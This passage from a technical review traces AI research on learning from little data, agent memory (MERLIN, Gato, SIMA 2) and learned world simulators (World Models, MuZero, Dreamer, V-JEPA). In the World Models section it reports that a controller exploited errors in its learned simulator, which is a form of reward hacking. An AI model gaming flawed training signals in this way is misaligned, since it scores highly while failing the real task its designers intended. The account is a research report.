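Their main argument is that hand-built models may be hard to extend to many domains. A designer can borrow from the mature sciences of physics and human psychology, and the designers of BPL could work out for themselves that characters consist of strokes. It is much less clear how anyone would write a comparable model of conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears and the conventions of video games.

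A second argument is about how to count experience. Lake's group had criticised a rival network, by Rezende and colleagues, for needing extensive pretraining before it could draw new examples of a character. Botvinick and colleagues answer that BPL also depends on pretraining, because its designers drew on experience when they decided to build in strokes. This weakens the claim that BPL learns from little data, but it doesn't show that learned knowledge is better than built-in knowledge. They add that the rival network also worked on photographs of faces without redesign, which BPL, with its built-in strokes, could not do.

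They also argue that tasks should shape an agent's models. Newton's mechanics is good enough for everyday purposes but too crude for particle physics, and no agent has the resources to model everything in fine detail. But a model shaped by one task may leave out what the next one needs, as in the Frostbite variants. They therefore recommend fitting the model to the whole range of tasks the agent is likely to meet. They also recommend training it together with the procedures that use it to make decisions, so that the model and the procedures suit each other.

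Everyone in this exchange accepted some built-in structure. BPL had knowledge built in, and the neuroscience paper proposed boundaries between parts. Botvinick and colleagues wanted to fix mainly the network's general shape, and welcomed built-in assumptions if they were as general as those of a convolutional layer. The disagreement was about whether the designer or the learning process should supply the structure, though Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the two sides may be on "slowly converging paths".

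### Omniglot after 2017

Early progress on Omniglot was slower than the headline results suggested. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) found that many researchers had switched to an easier version of the recognition task, in which the candidates come from different alphabets. A prototypical network, which compares images through learned features, had an error rate of 4.0% on that version but 13.7% on the original. Researchers had paid less attention to the other four tasks, and no new system had attempted all five.

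The table gives error rates on the original recognition task. Before the test, systems trained on either 30 alphabets or five, which is closer to the number most people know.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Attention network, 2021 | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same, with rotated characters added to training | 1.75% | 4.9% |

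*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) describes the attention network, which uses a transformer's attention to compare the parts of two images, with no built-in notion of a pen or stroke. When allowed to assume that each test image matched a different character, it made no errors with 30 alphabets. Lake and colleagues had noted in their 2019 review that no deep learning system had reached human level without explicitly using compositional and causal structure, but by late 2021 one had done so on recognition.

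With five alphabets, however, the same network made five times as many errors as BPL unless its training included rotated copies of the characters. BPL's built-in strokes did replace data, as its designers claimed, but rotating images is an easy way to make more data, and it closed most of the gap.

Drawing and inventing characters seem to have depended more on built-in strokes. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) kept BPL's stroke-by-stroke program but let neural networks decide where each stroke starts, what path it takes and when the character is finished. The system handled four of the five tasks, with a 5.7% error rate on recognition. Its invented characters were structured more like real ones than BPL's basic samples were, although its strokes sometimes joined sloppily where BPL's fixed rules would have connected them.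 *Character Generation through Self-Supervised Vectorization* (2022) describes an agent that also draws in strokes and handles parsing and all three generation tasks, but not recognition. Both systems learned much more than BPL did, but their designers still chose strokes as the unit.

### Frostbite after 2017

Researchers now often limit agents to 400,000 frames of each Atari game, or about 1.85 hours of play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists eight agents under this limit, with Frostbite scores from 221 to 1,476. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists five, with scores from 1,939 to 3,377. The top score, 78% of the professional's, went to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and practises inside it. The 2025 paper gives the same agent only 909, so results for a single game are evidently unstable.

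With more practice, the networks outscore the professional. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports average scores of 5,183 for DreamerV3 and 4,561 for MR.Q after 10 million frames, which is about 46 hours of play and a twentieth of the original DQN's practice time. Neither agent started with any knowledge of igloos or ice floes. MR.Q does not plan ahead with a model, so its score supports the commentary's view that it was too early to limit model-free methods to a supporting role. The uncertainty is large, though, and DreamerV3's average could plausibly be as low as 2,151.

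People still learn the game far faster. In *AtariBench* (2026), current vision-language models scored below agents trained on each specific game, in a comparison covering 16 games and 30 seconds of play. Broad pretraining might be expected to help the vision-language models, since web images and text include plenty of igloos and polar bears. The benchmark doesn't measure how quickly the models would improve with practice.

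### Systematic generalisation with a standard transformer

Someone who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that recurrent networks often failed at this kind of recombination. Their 2023 paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used a standard transformer but changed the training. In each training episode, the network received a few examples from a new miniature language, in which one invented word might stand for a red circle and another for "repeat three times". It then had to interpret new combinations of these words. Memorising the meanings did not help, because they changed from episode to episode.

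On a test with such a language, people gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The training data also included typical human mistakes, and the network made similar ones. It still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training data.

This result supports parts of both positions. As the DeepMind commentary would have predicted, the network behaved compositionally without symbolic parts inside it. But it did require learning-to-learn, one of the ingredients on Lake's list, and people carefully designed the training episodes to provide the structure that they had not built into the network.

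### Which predictions held

The warning about gradient descent has held up worst. Large language models are fixed networks trained by gradient descent, and they can take on a new task from an instruction or a few examples, with no change to their weights. The warning was hedged, and people did have to invent the transformer, which fits the paper's remark that researchers, not algorithms, were driving the search for better architectures. But nobody had to build in intuitive physics or psychology first. Lake and colleagues had also hoped that work on those earlier abilities would improve the understanding of language. Engineers instead got fluent language directly, by training networks to predict text.

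The commentary's argument about reach has held up best. Language models can discuss cooking and architecture, and no hand-built model of conversation comes close to them. The commentary was less accurate about autonomous agents. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting text written by millions of people, and much less comes from agents building models to suit their own tasks. Neither side had emphasised human writing as a source of structure.

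Whether the brain is modular does not depend on what engineers build, but the claim that it is modular was less useful as a guide to engineering. A transformer repeats nearly the same layer many times, and its basic training reduces a single prediction error. This is close to the uniform design that Hassabis and colleagues contrasted with the brain.

The claim that people learn from far less data than language models do still holds. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 3 covers far more subjects and languages than any child, so the ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, but hardly by enough to remove it.

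Joshua Tenenbaum, a co-author of the 2016 paper, still favours explicit models. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), on which he is a senior author, proposes assistants that reason over structured models of the user, the task and the world, with language models among their tools. Collins and colleagues worry that abilities which merely emerge from training for other purposes may be brittle. A programming assistant of this kind would keep an explicit estimate of its user's goals and current understanding, and revise it as they worked together.

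## MERLIN: perception, prediction and memory as separate parts

*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) introduced MERLIN, a DeepMind agent that put into practice much of what Hassabis and colleagues had recommended the year before. MERLIN (short for Memory, RL, and Inference Network) has separate parts for perception, prediction, memory and action, and its design draws partly on theories of the hippocampus. DeepMind built it for tasks that require information missing from the agent's current view. A household robot has this problem when someone asks for a cup it last saw five minutes ago in another room.

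People chose MERLIN's modules and what passes between them. They also wrote the rules for storing and retrieving memories. Training supplied nearly everything else.

### One step of the agent

In its 3D environments, MERLIN acts 15 times a second. Each step works as follows:

1. The predictor forms a *prior*, a probability distribution over what the next state of the world should be. It bases this on earlier states, actions and memories.
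2. Encoders, one for each kind of input, convert the camera image, the agent's speed, its last action and reward, and any written instruction into a single list of numbers. The image alone contains 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers.
3. The predictor uses this list to correct the prior. The corrected distribution is the *posterior*, and the program draws from it a compressed state of 200 numbers.
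4. The policy, a separate network that chooses actions, receives the state, reads from memory and gives a probability for each of six movements.
5. The program writes the state into a new row of the memory matrix. The policy can read this matrix but not write to it.

For example, if the household robot turned a corner into the kitchen, its prior might include a table with a cup on it. If somebody had moved the cup, the new image would correct that part of the prediction.

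Reading from memory works much like a transformer's attention. A network produces a list of numbers, and the program returns an average of the memory's rows, weighted by how similar each row is to that list. At each step, the predictor reads from memory three times and the policy reads once.

Each row also has a second half, which the program later fills with a weighted sum of the states that followed. A landmark is therefore stored next to what the agent found after passing it. In a task where the agent had to learn which objects carried a reward, this second half was enough to classify an object correctly as good or bad 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the original state alone.

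### The two training signals

The predictor learns mainly by self-supervised prediction. Decoder networks try to rebuild all the inputs from the 200-number state, and another estimates the *return*, the total reward still to come. Training raises a quantity called the variational lower bound:

log p(o, R) ≥ Σₜ ( E[log p(oₜ, Rₜ | zₜ)] − KL[q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)] )

Here o stands for the inputs, R for the returns and z for the compressed states, while p(zₜ) is the prior and q(zₜ) the posterior. The left side measures how probable the observed inputs and returns are under the model. It is too hard to calculate directly, so training raises the right side, which is never greater than the left. The first term, averaged over states drawn from the posterior, is high when the state allows an accurate reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the posterior is from the prior, so it penalises predictions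 that needed a large correction.

The policy learns from reward, through a *policy gradient*:

Δθ ∝ Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Training adjusts the weights θ to make an action a, taken in internal state h, more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. In practice, MERLIN used a refined version of this rule that compares the rewards with the agent's predictions.

Wayne and colleagues stopped the policy's gradient from flowing back into the predictor. Reward could still affect the predictor through its estimate of the return, but the success or failure of particular actions could not directly change what the memory held. The researchers were testing whether memory needed end-to-end training, with gradients that run from a decision back to the moment of storage, and apparently it did not. Removing the block made no obvious difference on a navigation task, and a version that merged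 the policy into the predictor performed about as well. The experiments therefore support a separate training signal for memory, but give little support to a strict boundary between predictor and policy.

### Why reward alone trained memory badly

The researchers compared MERLIN with two agents that learned end to end from reward. RL-LSTM uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the past. RL-MEM adds an external memory matrix that works much like MERLIN's, but the agent has to use reward to learn what to store.

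To work out how a stored item affected a later reward, the training program must trace the calculation through every step in between. This requires a complete record of the network's states, so programs usually divide an episode into short windows and trace effects only within each one. In most of these experiments, the window was 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, while the longest task lasted six minutes. If a robot is rewarded for fetching a cup it saw five minutes earlier, that reward cannot improve the calculation that stored the cup's location.

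MERLIN used the same short window, but its predictor received an error signal at every step, so it could learn to produce informative states before any reward arrived. The program stored those states automatically.

RL-MEM illustrates Glasmachers's point that joint training does not force a memory module to store anything. MERLIN's predictor was given its own error signal, which made the modules perform their intended roles more faithfully.

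Making the window ten times as long improved the RL-MEM baseline on a few tasks, but RL-MEM then needed much more training and still scored below MERLIN. The longer window made no difference on a task with three "water mazes", in which the agent must remember where a hidden platform is in each maze.

### Card matching and navigation

Delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the baselines also failed at a very short game. In the children's game Memory, a player turns over one card at a time and scores by finding matching pairs. The researchers laid out 16 cards with Omniglot characters and allowed 24 moves, the most a perfect player would need. They shifted, rotated and resized each character slightly at every viewing, so the agent could not simply match pixels.

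MERLIN learned an optimal strategy. In one recorded game, it read the memory row for a matching card one step before turning that card over. Neither RL-LSTM nor RL-MEM solved the game, although their training window covered all 24 moves. Wayne and colleagues argue that reward is an indirect and inefficient way to learn what to store. An agent trained only on reward must learn by trial and error which features distinguish the characters, whereas MERLIN's predictor learns them by reconstructing the images.

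The navigation tasks took place in randomly generated buildings. The agent had to find a goal, and the program then moved the agent to a random place, from which it had to find the same goal again. The table shows the average number of visits to the goal in 90 seconds.

| Task | MERLIN | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline to navigate by | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
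| Larger building | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

RL-MEM did no better than RL-LSTM, so an external memory did not help here without a good way to learn its contents. Of the three agents, only MERLIN found the goal faster on later visits. The comparison with people is less informative because it involved only two professional game testers, who had 15 minutes to practise each task.

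Further tests support the labels on MERLIN's modules. A separate network could work out the goal's position on a 15-by-15 map from the predictor's internal signals, with an average error of 1.67 squares. The three memory readings also learned different roles within their hand-designed module. One mostly retrieved places just ahead of the agent, another retrieved places near the goal, and the third often retrieved doorways on the way there. The same pattern appeared across five separately trained agents.

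The researchers also removed parts of MERLIN one at a time. Performance fell sharply without the memory, and the agent needed to predict both its inputs and its return. People had to adjust the weight on predicting the return, because too little made the compressed state insensitive to reward and too much made it lose other sensory information. The version that predicted the clearest images did not perform best.

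### The Gated Transformer-XL

A year later, another DeepMind team tried a more general replacement for the LSTM, a 12-layer transformer that could attend to the agent's past (Parisotto, Song et al., 2019, *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*). Each layer stored its activations from the previous 512 steps, and the agent had no separate predictor or memory matrix.

The standard transformer failed almost completely. Each of its layers calculates an update, adds it to the signal passing through, and then normalises the result, which means rescaling the numbers to a standard range. Parisotto and colleagues instead normalised only the input to each calculation, as earlier work on transformers had tried. This left a direct path from the first layer to the last. They suggest that the agent could then learn first to react to what was in front of it and later to use its memory. They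 also replaced the addition with *gates*, small learned calculations that control how much of the old signal and how much of the update to keep.

The team tested the result on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in the 3D software that Wayne's group used. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to human performance. The second column caps each task's score at 100, so very high scores on a few tasks cannot offset poor scores on others.

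| Agent | Average score | Average with each task capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| LSTM | 99.3 | 84.0 |
| Transformer with reordered normalisation | 107.0 | 87.4 |
| MERLIN | 115.2 | 89.4 |
| Gated Transformer-XL | 117.6 | 89.1 |

Reordering the normalisation accounted for most of the improvement. The best gates added about ten points, but another type of gate reduced the score to 51.2. The transformer needed careful design too, but the effort went into the network's general shape rather than into separate modules.

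The Gated Transformer-XL clearly beat the LSTM trained with the same algorithm. It had about seven times as many weights as the LSTM, but a version roughly a third of its size still scored 111.5. Its advantage over MERLIN is much less certain. The two are level on the capped score, so the gated transformer's small lead comes from tasks on which it already exceeded human performance.

Parisotto and colleagues also acknowledge that MERLIN was trained differently, with another algorithm and for 100 billion steps, compared with 10 billion for the transformer. MERLIN also trained on its extra prediction error, which they call critical to its memory. For these reasons they report only MERLIN's final score and do not compare how fast the two agents learned. The DMLab-30 settings for their own agent also include a training signal besides reward, called pixel control.

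Even so, a general-purpose network needed only a tenth as many training steps to match a specially designed memory system. It didn't have MERLIN's predictor, and its training window was 95 steps, longer than MERLIN's but still short for episodes that can last thousands of steps. This result weakens the case that an agent needs such a predictor to learn to use memory, but it doesn't show which of the many differences between the systems mattered most.

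The researchers suggest that earlier memory designs may have failed to spread because they were hard to implement, whereas programmers could already download several versions of the transformer. Ease of use may therefore have mattered as much as the scores, which were close.

### Gato and learning from many tasks

MERLIN's memory system was replaced, but its principle of learning by prediction is close to how large models now learn. A language model in pretraining also receives an error at every step, without any reward, and has to build useful internal representations to reduce it. The main difference is that MERLIN's predictor learned from the agent's own experience of a few tasks, while a language model learns from text on almost every subject. The resemblance does not mean that one led to the other. The paper on Gato, DeepMind's next major generalist agent, names language models such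 as GPT-3 as the inspiration.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, describe images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. The team converted all the data into one sequence of tokens. Text became pieces of words, images became square patches, and each joint angle or motor command became one of 1,024 values. Gato learned to predict the next token, much like a language model, but only where that token was text or an action. It did not predict images, so in this respect its training was narrower than MERLIN's.

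Most of Gato's control data came from specialist agents trained with reward on particular tasks or groups of tasks, and Gato learned to imitate them. It reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It averaged 91.4% of the specialist's score on the DeepMind Lab tasks, but only 30.9% on the main set of Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato.

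Training on other tasks sometimes helped Gato learn a new one. Its robot data only showed red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After training on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, and some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. On the Atari game Boxing, however, a smaller version of Gato learned no better than a network that started from random weights.

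Gato was a step back from MERLIN in how much of the past it could use. It could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image could take up more than a hundred of them, so in some tasks its context covered only a few moments. On the real robot, which needed 20 commands a second, Reed and colleagues shortened the context to a single step. MERLIN's memory matrix had 1,350 rows, enough for every step of a 90-second navigation task.

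Later agents depended less on existing specialists. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot agent trained with Gato's procedure on 253 tasks. After a limited number of human demonstrations of a new task, it could practise the task and generate more data for the next round of training.

### SIMA 2 and the return of separate memory

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. Its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. The team trained this model further, first on recordings of people playing mixed with ordinary Gemini training data, then with rewards for completed tasks.

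SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, which had no language model at its core. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. Broad pretraining alone was not enough. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of a set of game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Gameplay training also made SIMA 2 score 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test.

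The agent can also learn a new game without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the videos. In the survival game ASKA, SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it passed all of them after several rounds of practice. The scores came from the same kind of model that guided the training, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test. But the agent also got much further in the game when people gave it instructions, and it built a shelter within an hour. The team has run the same process inside Genie 3, a learned simulator, which the agent uses for practice, not for planning.

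Memory remains a weakness. SIMA 2 has to respond quickly, so it can use only a short stretch of its recent history. For longer tasks, it is paired with Gemini Pro, a slower model. At regular intervals, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video, gives SIMA 2 an instruction and writes a text summary for its own next run. The 2026 robot model π0.7 can similarly take written subtasks from a second network.

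Like MERLIN's matrix, the summaries carry information beyond the short context. People can read the summaries directly, whereas the Wayne group had to train additional networks to find out what MERLIN's states contained. A summary can still omit a detail that matters later. *SIMA 2* shows examples of this arrangement, such as building a campfire from a diagram, but does not report how much the summaries improve the success rate.

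## World simulation: from physics engines to learned simulators

MERLIN's predictor predicted only one step ahead, mainly to help the agent build better memories. Other researchers wanted a predictor that could run for many steps, so that an agent could predict the results of its actions before taking them. The cup robot could use one to predict that a cup released at the edge of a table will fall. Video games already contained programs that do this, called physics engines. A physics engine stores the shape, mass, position and speed of every object, and repeatedly calculates where each will be a fraction of a second later.

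### The intuitive physics engine

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have something similar in their heads, an idea that Lake's group later adopted for its list of ingredients. Their model judges whether a tower of blocks will fall as follows:

1. It takes the true position of every block and shifts each one by a small random amount, because people cannot see positions exactly.
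2. It adds a weak random force, about as strong as a light tap, to allow for a breeze or a bump.
3. An ordinary physics engine calculates what happens next.
4. The model repeats these steps with new random numbers and averages the share of blocks that fell.

Suppose the top three blocks of a ten-block tower are balanced with 1 cm to spare. The blocks are 10 cm wide at their narrowest, and the typical random shift is 20% of that, or 2 cm. In four runs, the top part moves 0.6 cm inwards, 1.7 cm outwards, 2.4 cm outwards and 0.3 cm outwards. It stays up in the first and last runs. In the second, three blocks fall, and in the third, those three knock down two more. The average share of blocks that fall is (0 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.2, so the model rates the tower as somewhat unstable, although it would stay up in a single run without noise.

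Thirteen people rated 60 such towers on a seven-point scale. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the noisy model but only 0.64 with an exact simulation. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable, as the noisy model predicted.

The researchers had chosen the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so the later experiments are a stronger test. With the same settings, the model predicted the direction people expected a tower to fall, to within 45 degrees, for 89% of towers. It also predicted people's judgements well when some blocks were ten times heavier than others, and when people had to say which blocks would fall off a bumped table. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement drew on only three to seven simulations.

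Simple geometric features, such as the tower's height, predicted the answers less well. This does not settle how people make these judgments. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes a continuing debate over how far people rely on simulation, and *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that sufficiently general rules might serve the same purpose.

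As a design for a robot, the model leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the blocks in an image. It receives their positions as input. People also wrote the physics engine, which in this study handled rigid objects but not liquids or cloth.

### World Models and its tiny controller

A learned simulator avoids both problems by learning from video what to represent and how it changes. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for two simple games, reviving ideas that Schmidhuber published in 1990. Their agent has three parts. The vision part, V, compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The memory part, M, is a recurrent network that predicts the next list from the current one, the agent's action and a running summary of the past. The controller, C, chooses the action.

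In the first game, the agent drives a car around randomly generated tracks. V has 4,348,547 parameters and M has 422,368, but C has only 867. For each of three controls (steering, acceleration and brake), C computes a weighted sum of 32 numbers from V and 256 from M, then adds a constant. Because C is small, the researchers could train it with an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly different controllers and moves towards those that score best.

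V and M learned from 10,000 recordings of random driving, with no information about the score. The complete agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, above the 900 required to solve the game. The best earlier result on the public leaderboard was 838. Without M, the agent averaged 632 and wobbled around sharp corners.

M contributed its internal summary, which held information about what was likely to come next, but it did not plan the car's route. In the second game, Ha and Schmidhuber used M as a full simulator. The player must dodge fireballs in a room from the shooter Doom, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. M learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. The controller then trained entirely in M's simulation before playing the real game.

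At first, the controller learned to exploit errors in M. It moved in ways that kept M's monsters from firing at all, and sometimes made a forming fireball vanish. The real game can't be exploited this way. M was inaccurate in situations that its training data rarely covered, and training the controller for a high score pushed it toward those situations. The controller also had access to M's internal signals, which made the errors easier to exploit.

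Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction.

| Temperature | Score inside the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the simulator, but in the real game it scored slightly below the random-play average of 210. A temperature of 1.15 gave the best real score, well above the 750 needed to solve the game. But finding that temperature requires testing in the real game, because choosing by simulator score would select the wrong one.

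Because V was trained separately, it learned to reproduce whole images regardless of which details mattered for the task. Ha and Schmidhuber report that it captured the brick patterns on Doom's walls but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for the driving task. They could have trained V and M together, but found separate training more practical.

### MuZero and Dreamer

Later systems trained these parts together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes work that merged vision and memory into a jointly trained model from work that changed what the model has to predict.

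MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, belongs to the second line. It has three learned functions:

s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

In MuZero, the function h turns the observations so far into an internal state. Given a state and an action a, g predicts the immediate reward r and the next state. From any state, f predicts the policy p (which actions look promising) and the value v (the total reward still to come). To choose a move, MuZero explores a tree of possible futures by applying g and f repeatedly, 800 times per move in board games.

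Training runs the model five steps forward and compares its predicted rewards and values with what happened in play, and its policies with the moves the search preferred. All three functions learn together from these errors. The model never has to predict an image, so its state need not resemble a board. If the cup robot learned this way, it could ignore the pattern on the tablecloth.

MuZero matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero searched with a perfect simulator of the rules and MuZero had to learn its own. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games. But its learned model keeps only what matters for one kind of reward, so it might lack the information to plan for a different goal, such as losing at Frostbite on purpose.

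Dreamer belongs to the first line. Its world model compresses images, predicts the next compressed state after each action, and learns by reconstructing the images and predicting rewards. Two other networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward, train on imagined sequences about 15 steps long. These sequences consist of compressed states, so the program doesn't have to generate images. The agent then plays the real game, and the new recordings improve the world model. This loop also limits the problem Ha and Schmidhuber saw, in which a controller exploits errors in the model, because playing the real game soon produces data that contradict those errors.

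In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that the third version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a curriculum. A player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep underground, using only the screen image and an inventory. Dreamer learned this within 100 million steps, or about two months of play, though it received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. An earlier OpenAI agent had also reached diamonds, but only after learning from recordings of people.

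Dreamer kept the assembled design's boundary between the world model and the networks that choose actions. Gradients from those networks do not update the world model, much as in MERLIN. But Dreamer trains vision and memory together instead of separately.

### Built-in objects against general video prediction

None of these systems had a built-in idea of an object. Researchers could test whether a learner needs one to acquire intuitive physics by using a method from infant research. In a *violation-of-expectation* test, the subject watches a possible event and a matching impossible one. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible event. With a network, researchers measure prediction error instead and call it surprise.

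PLATO, a DeepMind system, has objects built in. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a perception module that turns each object into 16 numbers and a dynamics module that predicts those numbers for the next frame, accounting for how the objects affect one another. Peter Battaglia, who had led the block-tower study, and Matthew Botvinick, who had led DeepMind's reply to Lake's group, both worked on the paper.

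The test covered five concepts, with 5,000 sets of videos for each. Every set contained two possible videos and two impossible ones made by cutting and rejoining the same frames. In one impossible video, a ball rolls behind a pillar and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap. Every pair of neighbouring frames also appeared in a possible video, so a network could not identify the impossible videos from a single image or a sudden jump. A set counted as correct if the impossible videos produced more total error. The comparison network had the same design and as much capacity to describe each image, but it described the whole scene with a single list of numbers.

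| Concept | PLATO | Same design without separate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects follow continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects change direction plausibly | 73% | 69% |
| Objects persist when hidden | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Properties such as shape do not change | 66% | 49% |

PLATO still averaged about 75% after training its dynamics module on 28 hours of video, compared with 50% for guessing, so the inductive bias saved data. But the program that generated the videos also gave PLATO the exact outline of each object and tracked which object was which. Piloto and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that in early trials PLATO's advantage shrank when the training videos were more like the test videos.

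V-JEPA, developed at Meta, has no built-in objects. It learns from ordinary internet videos with parts hidden. An encoder turns the visible parts into a learned description, and a predictor estimates the description of the hidden parts:

error = ‖p(f(visible)) − f̄(hidden)‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and f̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. As in the robot model VLA-JEPA, the target is a learned representation rather than pixels.

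In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, without further training, on three sets of paired videos in which one video was physically impossible. It picked the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A network that predicted pixels and two large models that answered in text scored close to chance. V-JEPA still scored above 70% on each IntPhys concept when trained on only 128 hours of distinct video. Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not have to be hardwired. However, V-JEPA did best at judging whether objects persist, and it did not significantly outperform an untrained network on collisions or solidity.

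Accuracy fell from 98% almost to chance on a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which used realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects were out of sight. V-JEPA scored 54%, its successor V-JEPA 2 scored 58%, and people scored 96%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reported accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for classifiers trained on the internal signals of several video models, including a larger V-JEPA 2.

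PLATO's scores and V-JEPA's 98% come from different tests, but Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, ran V-JEPA models on PLATO's test videos. A large V-JEPA scored about 68% on continuous paths, compared with PLATO's 89%, and all four models they tried scored below 50% on changes of direction. The model with built-in objects therefore did better on this test, but the comparison was unequal because PLATO had trained on simulated scenes of the same kind and received the object outlines, while V-JEPA had seen neither.

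Prediction error may also be a poor measure of physical understanding. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In both cases, the model's error was higher on average when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. Stopping is normal on a platform but impossible over an opening, so the error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was physically possible. If the test had used only the opening, V-JEPA 2 would have appeared to understand that objects fall without support.

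### LeCun's blueprint

V-JEPA is one part of a larger design. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a complete agent with six modules in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task at hand |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the senses |
| World model | Fills in what perception misses and predicts future states, including the results of actions |
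| Cost | Measures how bad a state is, using fixed built-in drives and a trainable critic that predicts future cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost |

If the agent had to fetch a cup, the configurator would set a low cost for having the cup in hand. The actor would propose a series of arm movements, the world model would predict the resulting states, and the cost module would score them. Since the modules are differentiable, the actor could improve the planned movements by using gradients as well as by trying alternatives. With practice, a faster network could learn to produce the same actions without planning. LeCun also expects the fixed drives to help keep such agents safe.

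LeCun's proposed agent is divided into modules by hand, as in earlier cognitive architectures, but nearly all the knowledge inside the modules comes from training. LeCun presented no experiment with the whole agent and left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complex task into steps. Soar handled this with impasses and hand-written rules.

### V-JEPA 2, Genie 3 and the new companies

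Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, turned part of the blueprint into a working robot controller. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, which also takes the robot's actions as input, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an arm, a program tries many action sequences in the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to a photograph of the goal. The arm carries out the first action, and the program plans again.

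The controller worked in two laboratories absent from the training data, where it picked up a cup or a box and placed it elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. But people had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps, and planning took about 16 seconds per action. The controller has perception, a world model, a simple cost function and a search for actions, but no configurator. π0.7, which can work without predicted images, handles much longer household tasks.

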